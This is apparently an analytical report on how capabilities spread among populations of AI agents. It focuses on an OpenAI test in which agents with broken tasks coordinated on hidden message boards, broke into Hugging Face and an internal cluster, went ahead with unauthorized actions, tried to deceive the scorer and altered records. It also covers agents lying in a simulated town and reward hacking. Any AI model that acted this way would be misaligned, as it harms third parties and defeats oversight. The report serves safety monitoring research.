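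Two accounts of the case appeared on August 26. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarizes the company's investigation, and a longer technical report gives the details. Wijk and colleagues wrote the other account after six days at OpenAI's offices. Two of the three work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

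### Broken tasks and persistent models

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent has to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are broken because the specified weakness cannot lead to the flag. OpenAI reports that 198 of the tasks (22 percent) had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

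When a task was broken, most agents looked for another way to pass instead of giving up. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with reduced safeguards. Some agents had far larger reasoning budgets than OpenAI's products allow. The longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to exchange messages.

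OpenAI's technical report calls this a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", but its timeline begins with a similar case. In May, during training, an agent needed a file it could not get and left a note asking other agents for it. Agents that keep working on tasks they cannot complete may be fairly common wherever companies run many agents.

### From one message to 1,200 agents

The agents worked in separate sandboxes but downloaded software from the same internal store, where they could leave text for others to read. By late afternoon on July 8, a few were exchanging messages there. About five hours later, an agent with a broken task started a second message board by asking for ideas, and this became the main one.

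Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on it. After six hours, there were 76 agents and 1,953 messages. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files. Much of the later growth came from new groups of agents that OpenAI launched on July 10 and 11, so it depended on how many agents OpenAI started as well as how readily they joined.

The 1,200 were still a small minority of the agents in the test. OpenAI has not published the total, but if it was 30,000, someone who read 20 random transcripts would have had a 44 percent chance of seeing none from a member of the board.

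Behavior on the board itself changed much faster. On July 10, an agent found login details for Hugging Face accounts exposed on the internet and posted them. Early the next morning, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose private data, and another agent confirmed the result. As in the collusion game described earlier, one visible success was enough to change what most of the group did. Wijk and colleagues found that, among 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, the share taking part rose from about 20 percent to over 90 percent that day, although some joined only briefly.

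The attack slowed after about 1:30 a.m. on July 12, when many agents stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators ranked as the main coordinators. They do not know why the agents stopped. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13.

### Roles and conventions

About ten hours after the main board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of findings, and the new agent became the most important coordinator of the next two days. It sent about 20 percent of all assignments on July 9, about 5 percent by July 11, and roughly 10 percent over its active periods. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to it.

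The other 90 percent of assignments came from elsewhere, so removing this coordinator would probably not have stopped the group. Some agents recruited others for experiments, some managed shared resources, and others specialized in one part of the attack. They could veto a plan or ask one another to wait, and most complied. This system had obvious weaknesses. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal and went ahead when nobody replied. OpenAI describes another agent that stopped because an action was unauthorized, then continued when a fellow agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline.

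A few agents refused to take part. But when Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered alerting a person, they found between three and six. None of those agents alerted anyone, so an operator could not have relied on the agents to report one another.

The investigators could also trace how a convention spread. On the evening of July 9, an agent created and announced a personal mailbox, a place on the board for messages addressed to it. No agent ever wrote to it, and it would have been easy to dismiss, like the first weak use of citrate in *E. coli*. Five hours later, another agent created a mailbox, apparently without having seen the first. A third mailbox appeared about 13 hours after the first, and within seven minutes another agent had looked at it and copied the idea. This is the earliest clear case of copying that the investigators found. By the end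 of July 13, more than 19,000 messages had used mailboxes.

### What the group could do that its members could not

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached milestones that even very long-lived agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. OpenAI likewise says that pooling work raised the agents' capabilities "well beyond" those of any one agent.

The best evidence comes from experiments that could not benefit the agent running them. Some were likely to ruin that agent's own task, and others produced a result only after it had submitted its answer and stopped running. Agents with little budget left often ran these experiments, sometimes under pressure from other agents, and the rest of the group received the results. A lone agent could not have learned anything this way, however large its budget.

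The evidence is less clear for the other milestones. The group had far more computing power than any one member, so its success might be due to the total effort rather than the communication. A proper comparison would give the same number of agents the same tasks and budgets but no way to communicate. Nobody has published one, and OpenAI has closed off access to the model that did most of the work.

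The group also wasted much of its effort. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, Cotra says that within about four hours the agents had a general way to produce correct flags, which OpenAI's scorer would have accepted. The agents wrongly expected a further check, so they spent days trying to deceive the scorer and in some cases altered records that the investigators later relied on. By July 13, they had found no general way past the imagined check. Wijk and colleagues say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

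Mistakes spread through the board too. When some agents' working environments began to restart without warning, others pooled their reports to find the cause. At first they blamed memory errors, until counterexamples accumulated. One agent then forecast the next wave of restarts from very little data and told a team to prepare for it, but the forecast was wrong. Later agents set up automatic logging and learned a minor detail of how the restarts worked. The group could correct its errors, but a confident message on the board was poor evidence that an agent had gained an ability.

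### How OpenAI found out

People at OpenAI saw parts of this activity several times before they understood it:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | One left a note asking for a missing file | No known response |
| Late May | They exchanged notes and reached the internet | An internal team saw an agent doing both |
| June 26–27 | They gained administrator access to the software store | A security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents using a message board |
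| July 4–6 | Their activity overloaded the store | OpenAI investigated the outage and rebuilt the store, which erased the board |
| July 8 | They created new boards | No known response |
| July 11–13 | They broke into Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face disclosed an attack on July 16, without knowing that OpenAI's agents were responsible |
| July 19 | They gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | A security alert led OpenAI to stop the test |

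Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted the June 27 alert, after which on-call staff decided the test could continue. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the outage a week later did not know about the board or what it meant. They treated the episode as a security breach, closed the routes they knew about and let testing resume on July 7. The agents were communicating again the next day by a different method.

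On July 20, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack. This was 69 days after the first note in May and 12 days after the boards reappeared. OpenAI staff had found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files and warned Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of them after it was broken into.

One of the three security alerts responded to unusual network traffic, another to a failing service and the third to odd use of credentials. None was designed to detect agents communicating or working together. The alerts picked up side effects of the agents' activity, which a less conspicuous group might not have produced.

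OpenAI had a tool that monitors models' written reasoning but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI says the tool's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI tested this knowing what had happened. The June alert also shows that a correct warning may achieve little, since staff learned of the message board within a day or so but did not recognize it as a reason to stop.

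### The limits of the evidence

OpenAI set the dates for the outside investigation, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the data came from July 7 or later. OpenAI is therefore the only source for what happened in May and for what the agents did after July 13. OpenAI could also remove unpublished information from the outside report, although Wijk and colleagues say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

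Within those dates, the records are good but incomplete. The investigators picked 100 messages at random and identified the agent that wrote the message for 99 of them and the exact action for 93. They estimate that their records cover a little over 90 percent of the activity on the main board. But Cotra, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, also counts three other boards in the same software store and at least two places on the open internet where agents communicated.

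The investigators had earlier misunderstood the activity because their record of it was incomplete. Their first set of about 285 transcripts covered only around 30 percent of it, and until their last visit they thought the leading coordinator's name referred to a phase of a project.

The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so AI agents did most of the analysis. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. They made errors that the investigators sometimes missed for a long time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues warn that this may have made the group look better coordinated than it was, and they cannot rule out that the analysis agents were deliberately deceptive.

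The findings therefore vary in reliability. The count of about 1,200 members closely matches the result of a simple text search for agents that had used the board. The count of 700 attackers depends on an AI model's classification of each transcript, and the estimates of who assigned work to whom depend on two such classifications, which may not match.

### Ten agents in a simulated town

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) deliberately left ten agents alone for 15 days in each of five versions of a simulated town with more than 40 locations. Four towns each used a different model for all their agents, and the fifth mixed the four models. The agents had over 120 tools, several kinds of lasting memory and access to live news. They could vote on rules, on how to share resources and on adding new tools or agents. An agent died if it ran out of energy or if the others voted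 to remove it. The rules forbade theft, violence and arson, but the software let agents commit all three.

The researchers measured eleven things, including survival, crime, voting, public writing, relationships, inequality and dishonesty. Some of the results were:

| Model in the town | Agents alive at the end | Forbidden acts, as a share of all actions | Articles added to the constitution | Standard tools that at least three agents used | New tools made |
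|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0% | 32 | 72.6% | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 5.3% | 12 | 76.9% | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 4.6% | 0 | 56.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0.4% | 0 | 21.4% | 0 |
| All four | 3 | 0.04% to 4.2%, depending on the model | 15 | 82.1% | 1 |

Each row describes one run. Akkil and colleagues say that repeated runs ended in broadly the same way but with different numbers. They used cheaper models rather than each company's best, so the table is not a ranking of companies.

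All the agents in the Grok town were dead within four days, and the towns' crime counts had clearly separated within the first week, which suggests that the models differed from the start. The paper therefore gives little support to the researchers' explanation, reported in Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, that the agents had ample time "to evolve distinct personality traits and behaviors". The researchers hope that early data could predict how a population will end up, but they noticed this early pattern after the runs had finished and did not test any forecasts.

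The paper also argues that an agent's conduct depends on its neighbors. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6 percent of their actions when they lived among themselves, but in only 0.4 percent in the mixed town. The difference is large, but it comes from three agents in one run. Claude agents committed no forbidden acts among themselves and three in 8,168 actions (0.04 percent) in the mixed town, an increase that could easily be chance.

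The crime count also did not include some misconduct. Agents in the Claude town committed no forbidden acts, but the researchers confirmed 18 cases there, more than in any other town, in which an agent falsely claimed to have run out of credits and asked others for more. They could confirm these cases because the software recorded every balance. An AI classifier alone would have been less reliable, since the records confirmed only 12 of the 28 cases of deception it flagged in the mixed town.

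There was little sign of capability growth. Agents across all five towns added only two tools, one used six times and the other three, and each had fewer than three users. Agents in the mixed town voted to create a new agent and wrote it a letter of welcome. The system marked the proposal as implemented, but the new agent never appeared. The closest thing to cumulative work was a statistical analysis that one agent published, which built on four earlier papers written in the town. However, none of the study's eleven measures tested whether agents could do something at the end that they could not do at the beginning.

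### Shared records and selection

In Tierra and Avida, new abilities spread because their carriers left more offspring. Later reports describe the July population as separate runs that OpenAI itself had started. Fortune's earlier article, *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026), had suggested reproduction. Reporting a talk by OpenAI executives about the activity in May, it said that a model "spun out multiple iterations of itself". Cotra had also thought that one agent might have launched the others, but found that she was wrong.

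A successful agent on the board did not lead to more agents like it, and a test, unlike training, does not change a model's parameters. Selection among agents therefore cannot explain what the group learned between July 8 and July 13.

Shared records explain it better. The founder's notes allowed its successor to continue the work, and projects outlasted the agents that began them. On July 19, agents running on another internal model, trained differently, found material that earlier agents had left in the software store. According to OpenAI, they used it to regain administrator access. These agents had inherited nothing from the July 8 group except its files. The case is an imperfect test because both models came from the same company and may have learned similar habits.

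Selection did play a part before July. OpenAI found that agents in training had occasionally used improvised channels to collaborate, and that training then reinforced the behavior. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behavior more likely, so it is a form of selection even though no agent reproduces. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious forms, such as sharing data, increased sharply.

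*Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public* argues that training models while a message board was active created a feedback loop. The timeline fits this, since the agents that restored communication on July 8 ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board existed. Erasing the board removed the agents' notes but not what the model had learned, which may be why a new board appeared so quickly. Nobody can say how much difference the training made without comparing a similar model trained where no board existed. An agent with a broken task and signs of other agents nearby might have thought of asking for help anyway.

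The records also underwent a kind of selection, as scripts in a shared folder can. Agents ignored the first mailbox and copied a later one, and a method for signing messages passed from the first group to agents that found the board after July 13. The argument that growth occurred without selection therefore holds for the agents during those five days, but not for their methods or their earlier training.

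Shared records were not enough either. Agents in the simulated towns had public blogs, notice boards and a procedure for adding tools that everyone could use, but they made only two tools. The July agents ran on stronger models, were far more numerous and shared a difficult problem. The two cases differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most. In the Z80 experiment, where researchers could vary one condition at a time, even the amount of contact between groups changed which tasks the programs learned to solve.

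## Applying the measures to deployed agents

To apply artificial life measures to AI agents, an operator has to choose what to count, record where each item came from, estimate how much of its spread could be due to chance, and test whether it lets the agents do anything new. Some of these steps are established practice, researchers have tried others on AI agents in experiments, and the rest are only proposals.

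### What to count

Scripts are the easiest components to count, because the software that runs them can log every use. Deciding when two scripts are the same is harder. *Phronix* (2026) describes a system that agents use to save their solutions as tools. The system strips the function's name, comments and built-in description from each new tool, computes a fingerprint from what is left, and refuses to save the tool if the fingerprint matches an existing one. This catches duplicates under another name, but would presumably miss a copy with one altered line. An operator would also have to group scripts by descent, much as Channon had to ignore harmless changes to genetic rules in Geb.

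Comparing exact text can also make old material look new. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) examined 121 runs in which language models repeatedly edited programs to raise a score. In the median run, about 30 percent of the added lines were identical to lines the same lineage had deleted, typically five iterations earlier. An observer who compared each program only with its parent would have counted these lines as new. Comparing each program with everything that came before it, as the MODES novelty measure does, avoids this error.

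A prompt can also be a component. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran populations of 20 agents that answered arithmetic questions and differed only in their prompts. A language model created each newcomer's prompt by rewriting an existing agent's, so the exact wording rarely lasted longer than the agent that used it. The researchers instead counted how many of the 20 founding prompts still had descendants.

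Tool calls are easy to log, but when a tool is as general as a command line, the log can record many different abilities under one name. Message patterns have the opposite weakness, because they can suggest a new ability where there is none. A count of message formats would have clearly shown the mailboxes that spread among OpenAI's agents in July, but a format's popularity shows only that agents are coordinating.

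### What to record

Version histories are standard in software, and some experimental agents already keep similar records of their saved items. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), each store of saved items has a version number and a code identifying the previous version.

That is enough to draw a family tree but not to rerun any part of it. To make reruns possible, Pelleriti and colleagues kept each program's full text and parent, the prompt and other context given to the model, the test results, and the environment needed to run the program again. They left out any run they could not replay.

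An agent can also combine ideas from several scripts without copying a line from any of them. *TerraLingua*, an experiment in which agents leave written notes in a simulated world, gave a language model everything an agent could see when it wrote a note and asked which earlier notes had influenced the new one. The method has been tried only in simulation, and it can produce false links because agents that run on the same model may have the same idea independently, as two of the July agents apparently did with mailboxes.

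A log of what each agent opened would help, since an agent is unlikely to have derived its work from a script it never opened. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) had part of such a record for *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, their study of a small public wiki that agents in an OpenAI test used in June 2026 to pass one another questions and answers. The wiki's history let them reconstruct what each agent could have seen before it wrote, but not what it read.

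### Building a shadow from the log

Scripts in a folder do not die, so their shadow has to randomize agents' choices instead of births and deaths. An operator can keep the logged times at which agents used scripts but replace each choice with a random script available at that time. Repeating this many times shows how much use the most popular script would get by chance.

In *Darwinian evolution of culture as reflected in patent records*, Buchanan, Packard and Bedau measured the activity of more than three million American patents by counting the citations each received. For comparison, whenever a real patent cited an earlier one, a shadow patent cited an earlier shadow patent at random. The most cited real patents had orders of magnitude more citations than any shadow patent, and they concluded that the patents' content explained the difference.

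They also corrected for citations that are weak evidence of usefulness. For example, they gave a citation a quarter of its normal weight if both patents had the same owner. This sharply lowered the scores of inkjet patents, because Canon owned most of them and its later patents heavily cited its earlier ones. An operator would similarly have to discount an agent's repeated calls to its own script.

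However, a shadow that gives every item an equal chance is too weak a baseline. Bentley, Hahn and Shennan (2004) showed in *Random drift and culture change* that random copying, with no regard for quality, can explain the very uneven popularity of first names, archaeological pottery and patents.

The agents on the wiki seem to have copied in this way. When they wrote on an existing page, they chose it roughly in proportion to its share of the last 100 edits. De Marzo and colleagues simulated agents that create a new page 26 percent of the time and otherwise pick one of the last 100 edits at random and write on that page. In the simulation, 2.8 percent of pages attracted at least 20 agents, compared with 3.1 percent on the real wiki. The popularity of the busy pages is therefore no evidence that they were useful, though they may have been.

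A fairer shadow would therefore make each script's chance of being used depend on how visible it was, measured for example by its share of the last 100 uses. But if a script is visible because agents find it useful, this shadow already includes part of its usefulness, and a moderately useful script may never stand out.

Neither shadow accounts for changes that agents make when they rewrite an item. Pilgrim and colleagues ran a comparison that does. In each round, they replaced two randomly chosen agents with new ones, whose prompts were rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents' prompts. Accuracy still rose from 38 to 67 percent over 25 rounds. With only ten runs, this could be chance, but the model may also have tended to add instructions that encourage careful work. If the rise is real, it is about half the increase from 37 to 94 percent in a population where wrong answers could bankrupt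 an agent. Unlike random mutations, which seldom improve a digital organism, a language model's rewriting may improve a prompt without any selection.

Researchers have used random reassignment on patents and tried related comparisons on AI agents. Using random reassignment to monitor a company's deployed agents is still a proposal.

### A script that becomes popular

The numbers in this example are invented. A company runs 60 agents that share a folder of 40 scripts. Each day they make 200 separate choices of a script, with repeated calls in one job counted once. On day 1, an agent saves a script that reconciles suppliers' statements with the company's own accounts. Its use grows as follows:

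| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times agents chose the script | 2 | 4 | 7 | 12 | 19 | 27 | 35 | 43 | 50 | 54 |

In a shadow that gives all 40 scripts an equal chance, each is used five times a day on average. The chance that any script reaches 16 uses on any of the ten days is about 2 percent, so the operator sets the threshold at 16. The real script crosses it on day 5.

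The operator also builds a shadow that accounts for visibility. Its agents choose from the last 50 uses in the log 70 percent of the time and from the whole folder otherwise. If this shadow's threshold is 40, the script crosses it on day 8.

By then, luck and visibility are unlikely to explain the script's popularity. But agents may prefer it because it has a clear name, or because it saves time on a job they could already do. Or the script may let them reconcile statements they used to get wrong. The usage figures could look the same in each case, so the operator still cannot tell whether the agents have gained a new capability.

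### Rising signals without a capability

Ban, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-to-Capability*, tested whether three signs of progress that researchers commonly rely on can be trusted: saved items accumulate, an agent's behavior changes when it loads them, and scores rise. They described three systems that showed all of these signs but still failed to form a capability or to build on one.

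They used Gomoku, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 15-by-15 board and the first to get five in a row wins. Gomoku is easier to judge than most real tasks because a researcher can restore any position exactly, log every move, and use a simple program to list the good moves in the chosen positions without consulting the agent.

Three systems built on the same language model learned by playing against three programmed opponents. Reflexion writes a short lesson after each game. Voyager writes small programs, called skills, and a script that decides which skill to call. The third system, a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine, rewrites its own strategy code. The researchers then froze all three systems and tested them on 1,876 fixed positions. They also had Voyager and the Darwin Gödel Machine play 20 full games against the strongest opponent.

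To become a lasting capability, a saved item has to pass through five stages:

- Formation: the agent saves the item, and later decisions draw on it.
- Activation: in the same position, the agent's moves with and without the item differ by more than random variation.
- Positive effect: the moves are better overall, not just different.
- Safe reuse: in actual play, no other part of the system cancels an effect that works.
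- Extension: later versions keep the gain and add to it.

Ban and colleagues consider a capability formed when an item has a positive effect and its reuse is safe. Extension matters only after that.

Reflexion failed to show a positive effect. Its lessons changed the model's move in 60 to 78 percent of 1,756 game positions, but two runs without lessons also differed from each other in 47 percent. With one set of lessons, the share of good moves rose from 8.0 to 10.3 percent. The model had mostly stopped placing stones on occupied points, which raised the share of its moves that were legal from 49.8 to 83.5 percent, but the share of those legal moves that were good fell from 16.0 to 12.3 percent. None of the six sets of lessons improved the model's choice among legal moves.

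An operator might reasonably consider that progress, since some of Zhao and colleagues' household agents had lacked mainly the correct command format. Either way, Reflexion's success rate was too low to count as a capability.

Voyager's skills did have a positive effect. The full system found good moves in 459 positions where its first-round skills had not, and missed them in 73 where those skills had succeeded. In every game it built a row of four with both ends open, which normally wins. Yet it lost all 20 games. At move 19, both players could win on their next move, but Voyager's calling script checked for the opponent's threat first, so it blocked one winning point and the opponent used the other. When the researchers removed one attacking skill, the system won all 20 games and found good moves in 1,345 of the 1,756 positions, up from 1,076, so the skill had done more harm than good in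 the positions too. The 20 games followed only four different sequences of moves, so they are closer to four independent results.

The Darwin Gödel Machine went further before it declined. Version 4 was a side branch, so the table leaves it out:

| Version | Score that guided its evolution | Good moves in 1,756 positions | Wins in 20 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Not reported | 48.7% | 20 |
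| 1 | 150.4 | 78.6% | 0 |
| 2 | 275.2 | 70.7% | 15 |
| 3 | 347.0 | 70.5% | 19 |
| 5 | 357.8 | 64.6% | 9 |
| 6 | 312.6 | 63.0% | 0 |
| 7 | 312.6 | 63.0% | 0 |

Version 3 passed the researchers' test for a capability. Compared with the starting version, it gained 522 positions and lost 139, and it took all 19 of its chances to win in one move. Versions 5 and 6 gained no positions and lost more. Version 7 played differently from version 6 in only one of 7,234 positions.

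The table also shows how much a direct test depends on its choice of tasks. The starting version won every game, while version 1, which did best in the fixed positions, won none. Choosing good moves in isolated positions was evidently a poor guide to beating this opponent. Version 3 had "formed a capability" even though it won one game fewer than its ancestor.

The study used one game and one language model, so it cannot show how often these failures occur. But it does show that heavy use of saved lessons or code is not enough. Reflexion's lessons were in every prompt and the other two systems ran their saved code at every move, so a count of uses would have risen at the maximum rate in all three.

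### Testing frozen versions

The operator in the example therefore has to test what the agents can do. According to Ban and colleagues, *Beyond Endpoint Performance* describes such tests on experimental agents, in which successive frozen versions attempt new tasks with the saved items switched on and off.

The operator could take 50 supplier statements that no agent has seen and give them to a copy of the agents from before day 1 and a copy from day 10, each with and without the script. The results might look like either of these invented sets:

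| Agents tested | If the script is a convenience | If it adds a capability |
|---|---|---|
| Before day 1, without the script | 46 correct, 20 minutes each | 6 correct |
| Before day 1, with the script | 47 correct, 2 minutes each | 43 correct |
| Day 10, without the script | 46 correct, 19 minutes each | 7 correct |
| Day 10, with the script | 47 correct, 2 minutes each | 44 correct |

In the right-hand column, the ability comes from the script, so any agent that can open the folder has that ability. If the day 10 agents had done well without the script, the operator would have to look for another cause, such as the agents' saved notes. Counting valid attempts separately from correct answers would also reveal a gain like Reflexion's.

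A fair comparison with an older version requires tuning that version first. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of their mathematics runs and used 24 automated trials to adjust the numerical settings in each. In 13 of 15 cases, the adjusted program matched or beat the best score of the whole run. The apparent progress later in a run could often have come from tuning an earlier program.

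The tasks must also stay hidden from the agents and from the process that improves them. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored programming solutions on private tests and found that two of the four search systems had overfitted on at least 30 percent of the problems. On one problem, one system's rating on the private tests rose by about 1,600 points, while another's fell by about as much even though its public score had risen.

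With five attempts at each statement, the four conditions in the example require 1,000 runs, and somebody has to prepare the correct answers. That is practical for one suspicious script but not for every script in a large folder, so the shadow is useful for choosing what to test. The operator must also have saved the old notes and tools, and the old model must still be available.

### Testing groups

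To test a fleet for abilities that only the group has, an operator would need to run a copy of the whole fleet twice on the same tasks with the same computing budget, once with its shared folder and messages and once with every agent cut off from the others. Nobody has published this comparison for OpenAI's July agents, and it is only a proposal for deployed agents.

*TerraLingua* includes a similar comparison in simulation. In one version, agents could write notes but could not see existing ones. They averaged 3.29 notes each, compared with 5.31 in the ordinary version, which suggests that seeing other notes encourages agents to write more. But these populations also survived longer, probably because each agent had less to read. Cutting off communication changes both an agent's workload and its access to others' work, which makes the cause of any difference harder to identify.

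Group tests cost at least twice as much as running the fleet for the same period, and they need a sandbox that imitates the websites and accounts the agents normally use. Testing every smaller group is impractical, since 60 agents can form 34,220 groups of three. Testers can use the access logs to narrow the choice to agents that exchange work.

### Replaying from saved versions

Replaying the evolution of digital organisms showed when an ability had become likely to evolve. Researchers have tried such replays with language models only over short stretches. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 moments when a search had found a new best program and reran the prompt from each one ten times. The model nearly always produced a working program but almost never reproduced the original. The median score was 76 percent of the original program's score.

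This suggests that many of the gains were not one-off accidents, but it does not show how much of each gain the replays reproduced, because the percentage compares whole scores rather than improvements. In one case, the replays reached 96 percent of the new score by only matching the parent program's score.

Replaying a whole fleet would take far more resources. Ferguson and Ofria ran 50 replays from each saved ancestor. For a fleet of 60 agents and replays of ten days, that would take 30,000 agent-days per starting point, and the operator would also have to simulate the websites and customers the agents dealt with. An operator would probably consider this only after a serious incident, and only for a few versions.

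### When a measure decides what survives

Any of these measures becomes less reliable once it influences which agents or scripts the operator keeps, because selection favors anything that raises the score. That includes ability, but also other factors that are often easier to improve.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's Gomoku score included the length of its games against the strongest opponent, since a weak player usually loses quickly. Version 5 won 9 games and version 3 won 19, but version 5 scored higher because its games against that opponent were longer. The system used this score to choose which versions to keep and build on. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes a similar case, in which Avida organisms evolved to behave differently under test when the test decided which survived.

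Selection can also damage abilities that nobody is measuring. In another of Pilgrim and colleagues' markets, agents paid for each unit of text they produced but lost nothing for wrong answers. Agents using rewritten copies of profitable agents' prompts replaced those that went bankrupt. The agents did not know the rules and received no feedback, yet the average amount of text halved and accuracy fell from 37 to 10 percent. An operator who retires expensive agents creates similar pressure and could see costs fall while the quality of the work drops sharply.

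As a precaution, a company can reserve some of its tests for observation and keep them out of selection. In *TerraLingua*, the language model that judges the agents' notes similarly works outside the simulation, so the agents cannot learn to tailor their notes to it. This separation is hard to maintain because an alarm is useless if nobody acts on it, and removing the agents that set it off is a form of selection. The company can limit this effect by confirming each alarm with a different test before removing any agents, and by replacing tests it has already used to decide which agents stay. This too is only a proposal.

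### Measures that do not carry over

Physical complexity is probably the worst fit for AI agents. Adami and colleagues could compare the same 100 positions in every Avida program, but adding one line to an agent's script shifts everything after it, so position 40 in one script need not correspond to position 40 in another. Scripts also share many lines because the programming language requires them or a model habitually writes them, and the measure would wrongly count these lines as information that selection had preserved.

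Other measures fail because they assume that components die, that generations pass or that conditions stay the same:

| Measure | Why it does not carry over | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Activity based on survival | Useless scripts can stay in a folder forever | Count separate uses |
| Physical complexity | Positions in different scripts do not correspond | Remove one part at a time and test again, as Ban and colleagues did with Voyager |
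| MODES persistence filter | It waits a set number of generations, and agents that a company starts and stops have none | Wait for a set number of uses, chosen with a shadow |
| Channon's resetting shadow | It needs a running copy of the population, and copies of working agents could send real messages or payments | Reassign the choices in the log at random |
| High-order entropy | It detects repeated text, and agents often reword what they copy | Trace ancestry from records of what each agent opened |
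| Classes of long-term evolution | They require a long run under stable conditions, and operators keep changing models, tools and tasks | Test frozen versions before and after each change |

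## How soon a change would be noticed, and by whom

An operator can use frozen versions to check whether an ability is new, but only after somebody suspects that it is. How soon somebody suspects it depends largely on how often the operator looks and how fast the ability is spreading.

### The chance of finding a rare ability

Suppose a share *p* of the agents has a new ability and the operator tests *m* agents at random. Each of them lacks the ability with probability 1 − *p*, so:

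chance that at least one tested agent has it = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*

If 1 percent of the agents have the ability, testing 50 of them finds it about 39 percent of the time. A 95 percent chance takes about 300 tests, or about 3,000 if the ability is ten times rarer. (The formula assumes that the sample is a small part of the population.)

The share also changes while the operator is looking. In an invented example, one agent out of 1,000 gains an ability, and the number of agents that have it doubles every two hours while it is rare. The spread slows as fewer agents remain to adopt it, which produces a logistic curve:

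share after *t* hours = 1 / (1 + 999 × 2^(−*t*/2))

| Hours since first appearance | 0 | 4 | 6.7 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of agents with the ability | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1% | 1.6% | 6% | 20% | 51% |
| Chance that testing 50 agents finds it | 5% | 18% | 39% | 55% | 96% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

The ability takes about 13 hours to spread from 1 percent of the agents to half. If the operator tests 50 agents once a day and the ability appears at a random time of day, the operator has a 47 percent chance of finding it only after it has reached half the population. This happens when the first test comes after that point, or when the first test comes early and misses the ability, since the next test is a day later.

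Spreading the same 50 tests over the day lowers the chance of finding the ability too late. With 25 tests every 12 hours, that chance falls to 18 percent. With one test about every half hour, it is under 1 percent.

A larger population gives the operator little extra time. The ability reaches half of 1,000 agents after about 20 hours, and half of a million agents after about 40. The ability spreads more slowly when each agent can reach only a few neighbors, as in the grid of random programs. But if a company adds a script to every agent's instructions at once, the operator has no chance to catch it while only a few agents have it.

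Operators can also improve their chances of noticing a change by choosing which agents to test. In July, the OpenAI agents that could work longest were the most likely to join the message boards. Suppose there were 30,000 agents in all, and half of the boards' 1,200 members were among the 3,000 longest-running. Then 20 transcripts drawn at random from those 3,000 agents would have included at least one member's about 99 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for 20 drawn from all the agents.

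None of this helps with an ability that only the group has, because *p* is then zero.

### Imperfect tests and false alarms

The figures so far apply only if an agent with the ability always shows it when tested. If it shows the ability in only a fraction *s* of tests, *sp* replaces *p* in the formula. If 1 percent of agents have the ability and *s* is 0.6, the chance of finding it falls from 39 to 26 percent.

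More tests can make up for that, but not for testing the wrong thing. If the tests have only a one in three chance of including a relevant task, the 26 percent falls to about 9 percent, and it can never rise above one in three however many agents the operator tests. This seriously limits the detection of unplanned abilities, because nobody knows beforehand which tasks are relevant. Tests also go out of date. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a hypothetical booking agent that passes its tests in a marketplace with a handful of other agents, then six months later must compete with dozens for scarce slots.

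Suppose a test wrongly passes 1 percent of the agents that lack the ability. A batch of 50 such agents would then produce at least one false alarm 39 percent of the time. With one batch a day, there would be false alarms on about 144 days a year, and real alarms would probably be much rarer.

Retesting every agent that passes reduces false alarms to about one batch in 200, provided the errors are independent. But an agent that shows the ability 60 percent of the time has to show it twice, so the chance of finding the ability drops from 26 to 16.5 percent. A better second test would reduce that chance less, though it usually costs more.

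Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes using two stages like this to search for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during tests that were supposed to be offline. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access, and that set contained a fourth incident.

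The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2 percent, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A scan that discards 98 percent of the material can still leave far more than people could read, so the result depends heavily on the model that reviews the rest.

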